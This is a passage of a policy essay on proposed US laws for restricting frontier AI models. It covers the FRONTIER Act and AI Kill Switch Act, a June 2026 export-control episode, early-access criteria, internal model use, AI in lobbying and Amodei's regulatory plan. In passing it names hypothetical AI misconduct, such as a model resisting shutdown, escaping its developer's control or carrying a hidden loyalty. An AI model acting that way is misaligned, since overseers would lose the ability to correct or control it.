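|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| When | If a catastrophe is imminent | After a serious incident |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Publication | Final orders and withdrawals | None |
| Court review | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims | On a petition filed within 60 days |
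| Notice to Congress | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |
| Congressional override | None | None |
| Names of early-access partners | Not required | Not required |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Commerce Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before that order, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. A final order requires a written finding that includes the supporting facts.

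The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If officials used another method, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. This would close much of the gap in the June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary review but left the Commerce Department free to use export controls. Officials could still use them if they gave a different reason, such as the danger that foreigners would copy the model.

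The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to slow down or shut off their models. The government could order them to do so only after something had gone wrong, such as a model resisting a shutdown, escaping its developer's control or causing at least ten deaths. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the worry that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the model. A shutdown would also interrupt advocacy groups that depend on the model in the middle of a campaign.

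Under one clause in this bill, an order issued after an incident could include suspending users who the department thinks might break the company's terms of service. OpenAI's terms ban lobbying, so officials could in theory use an unrelated incident to have an advocacy group's account suspended. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent this, but deleting the clause would be safer.

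Congress would find it hard to override an executive restriction. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so it would usually need two-thirds of both houses. If restrictions instead expired unless Congress voted to extend them, the president would have to win the votes to keep them in place.

Neither bill had become law by early December. If this Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

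### How the June 2026 restriction would have gone

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days are a good test of both bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have had to conclude that the models posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The known trigger was a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards, which may not have met that standard. If it did, the department could still have applied its order only to foreigners, because the bill allows orders limited to certain categories of people.

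The department would also have had to warn Anthropic first or explain in writing why it couldn't. The government lifted the restrictions once Anthropic agreed to stronger guardrails, so a warning might have prevented the shutdown.

Four congressional committees would have had a copy of the order and its basis by 15 June, only a day before Bloomberg published the actual letter. The public would have had no right to see the order, because the department doesn't have to publish provisional orders. But the department would have had to publish its reasons on 26 June, when it let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, because the bill requires publication even of a partial withdrawal.

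Under the bill, courts would have had less power than they had in June. Legion Legaltech, which sued on 23 June, argued its case under existing law. The bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the claim was constitutional. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing within the department, where officials would have had to show adequate evidence. The real restrictions ended on 30 June, but under the bill, even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the department could have taken until 12 July to decide and kept the order in force for another week.

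The bill would have required better reasons for a restriction this short, but made a court less likely to stop it. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days, in private if necessary.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have changed nothing. A reported weakness isn't one of the incidents it covers, so the Department of Homeland Security could not have acted under it. The bill also doesn't limit other departments' powers, so the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter.

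Neither bill deals well with pressure that stops short of an order. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. The FRONTIER Act forbids other actions that have the "effect" of limiting a model because of an imminent catastrophe, and a court might decide that a request is such an action. To use that provision, though, OpenAI would have had to sue the officials whose approval it wanted.

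### Who counts as a trusted partner

Under the June order, the government and developers choose trusted partners without published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The paper also objects that the National Security Agency both writes the test for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the National Security Agency's work.

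Such criteria would make it harder to favour one political party. If early access were only for organisations that run power grids or maintain widely used software, neither the Republican nor the Democratic National Committee would qualify. If the criteria included organisations that foreign hackers often target, both would have a claim to early access. In either case, a committee that was refused access could cite the public criteria.

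Publishing the partners' names would help more, because outsiders could then see whether officials were following the criteria. The security objection is that hackers could use such a list to choose whose login details to steal. Officials could immediately give the names to congressional leaders of both parties and publish them after the model's general release.

The Federation of American Scientists stresses that the research centres don't depend on AI companies for money. The centres could catch technical mistakes, but they might be less willing to challenge political favouritism because they depend on the executive branch. The proposal dates from 9 October, when the government's framework was still secret.

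The FRONTIER Act might even help keep early access out of public view. It requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. But if the first users are under confidentiality rules for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Commerce Department and delay publication until it offers the model on other terms. The published report doesn't have to name customers.

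### Sharing models among institutions

Forethought proposes that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent parties to reduce the danger of exclusive access. It also proposes that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that each supplier has less power over them. If one company's model had a hidden loyalty to its chief executive, or if the company cut off service, the government could use another supplier's model.

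The report also recommends that legislatures have the technical expertise to oversee AI. The same reasoning supports giving them access to the models. One possible rule would give the legislature's research, budget and drafting offices an unreleased model on the same day that executive staff are allowed to use it for anything beyond testing. These offices serve all parties and are small enough for a developer to vet. Their version could block help with hacking and biology, which they don't need for work such as estimating the cost of a health bill.

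Courts need early access less, because judges usually have weeks to consider written arguments from both sides and a month's lead rarely matters. The larger risk is that government lawyers use an unreleased model against an opponent who can't get it. A court could require both sides to disclose any such use. Judges also hear cases about AI companies, so they have a particular reason to want more than one supplier.

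Rules are hardest to write for opposition parties, because a party gains most from a better model during a campaign, when its opponents have the strongest reason to deny it one. Giving every party in the legislature access on the same day would be fair between those parties but would disadvantage new ones. A simpler rule would forbid any party from getting a model before the public does. Parties could still benefit indirectly, because members on both sides can put questions to the legislature's research office.

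The risk of leaks seems manageable, because the developer could keep the model on its own computers and let these offices send requests to it. A more serious problem is that sharing depends on the cooperation of those with power. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections. It also thinks one developer might pull far ahead, in which case a second supplier would have only a weaker model to sell.

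Buying from several suppliers also makes any one company's refusal a weaker check on the state, as in the Pentagon dispute.

Some of this already happens, since both houses of Congress have approved several chatbots. But neither House bill would give Congress early access to a model.

### Models that only the developer uses

A developer's own staff get each model first, so rules on public releases don't affect their lead. That lead may be growing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

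California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already requires some disclosure about internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries aren't public.

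The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models report to the Commission's AI Office on how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. But the report is due around the time the model goes on sale in Europe, so regulators get little warning of how employees use the model in the months before that.

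The FRONTIER Act would require a similar quarterly summary for the Commerce Department. The very largest developers would also need outside reviews that cover internal use, with a redacted version made public. The act would bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, which could prevent California from strengthening SB 53.

All these rules concern catastrophes, so a company could follow every one of them while its policy department used an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a bill. Lawmakers could also require each release announcement to state when employees first used the model and which departments had it. Outsiders would then know how long employees had the model before the public did, which they now have to infer from chance remarks. A start date reveals very little about a company's methods once the model is on sale, though companies would object that it helps competitors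 learn them.

Disclosure alone would still let a developer's lobbyists use a better model than others have. A stricter rule would keep unreleased models away from the developer's policy staff, much as banks keep inside information away from their traders. Someone independent could check whether the developer had complied if they were allowed to read its access logs.

### AI in lobbying and public comments

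Federal law requires paid lobbyists to report their clients, issues and income every quarter, but not the AI they use. A rule requiring them to disclose this could help researchers test whether better AI brings more influence over law, by comparing how often officials accepted proposals from groups using different models.

Officials need to know whether a lobbyist used a model that the public couldn't get, and who supplied it. Disclosing only that a group used AI would soon be useless, because almost every group will use it. For mass campaigns, officials also need to know who paid and whether the named senders approved their messages. In the campaign against southern California's air rules, the board would have learned more from those facts than from the name of the software.

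The law treats paid lobbyists and ordinary citizens differently. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to disclose whom they worked for. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A rule for registered lobbyists would therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a rule for everyone who comments on a regulation.

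A general duty could also hurt the people who gain most from AI. Officials might ignore a tenant's letter because it had an AI label, even if the tenant had checked every word. Such a label cost players money in the group bargaining experiment. A landlords' association could avoid the label by paying someone to rewrite the draft. The duty would also be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell from a finished letter which model helped write it.

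Existing rules, such as California's SB 1159 and Anthropic's usage policy, deal mainly with deception. Neither House bill covers lobbying.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed the broadest set of rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for a federal law:

- developers would have to assess their models' risks
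- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without people in control
- the government would be able to slow development at the frontier

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could also get authority to block training or releases. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these rules. Its wait is only 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

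Under the plan, evaluators inside the companies could tell outsiders how far ahead the internal models are. The speed limit might shorten that lead, but only if the company released a new model during the wait, so that the public got it before the developer's engineers used it to build a better one. As described, the limit covers only AI development, so the company's lobbyists could use the new model from the first day.

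David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that large developers can absorb fixed compliance costs that start-ups can't. In October he made a similar complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and he expects it to reach smaller and smaller companies.

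The cost argument is sound but depends on the thresholds. A $5 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and outside verification only from those that have spent $10 billion. A fixed number of calculations is a poor threshold by itself, because computing keeps getting cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at current prices, so its threshold adjusts as prices change.

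Sacks also warned that the rules would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen give the safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Their reply is a reason to regulate some small models, but it also partly supports Sacks's point about who would bear the cost.

Another objection concerns who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, his first on the subject, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The November plan partly addresses this concern, since Congress would write the rules and the government would enforce them, but Anthropic would still have a large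 say if Congress started from its draft.

Some details are hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the federal rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The speed limit would also hurt the leading developer the most. Moonshot's best open model is about three months behind, so a 90-day wait that didn't bind Chinese companies could let Moonshot catch up.

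Anthropic's plan is weak evidence that gatekeepers use influence gained through AI to keep their control. The company is asking for limits on itself, and nobody has shown that its models helped it persuade lawmakers. By early December Congress had passed nothing, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI chief had also called for some form of limits or regulation.

### Making AI safer without deciding who gets it

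Sacks summed up the disagreement in an August post quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize". The Fortune columnist called this a false choice, because San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow safety rules. But some AI safety rules let officials decide who gets access first, which restaurant inspectors can't do.

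Testing, audits and incident reports involve little control over access. An evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous without having any say over who uses it. The power to stop a release gives more control, but a ban that applies to everyone doesn't give any outside group a better model than its opponents. The risk to lawmaking is greatest when officials or companies can choose which users get access, which cyber defence sometimes requires them to do.

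The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for particular people or purposes. An official could use this to block only hacking and leave everyone free to draft amendments, which would be much better than taking the whole model offline. The same clause would also let an official cut off one customer, which makes the two powers hard to separate. Congress could keep the first and prevent the second by allowing restrictions on dangerous tasks but not on named users, except users who had already misused the model.

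A power to block training raises a different problem, because it applies before there is anything to distribute. Like a review before launch, it gives a developer a reason not to oppose the administration on other legislation. On 10 June 2026 Amodei called for a legal power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Department used this kind of power over his own company when it ordered the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a law that Congress had not written for the purpose. That episode supports his case for a proper statute, but it is also a reason to give that statute short time limits and quick court review.

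If employees are right that some internal models are too dangerous to release, safety rules will also leave the developer with the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Releasing the models anyway would be reckless, but the company could restrict them to research and safety work, so that its lobbyists use the same models as everyone else. Independent evaluators could check that the company follows this restriction.

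*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product has caused harm. Stricter European liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. The main advantage of relying on liability is that it gives no official advance control over access. Its weakness is that no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, denies that liability alone can ensure safety and asks for regulation as well. Liability could also narrow access, because a company that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes would probably vet them more carefully, and a large trade association would pass that vetting more easily than a tenants' union.
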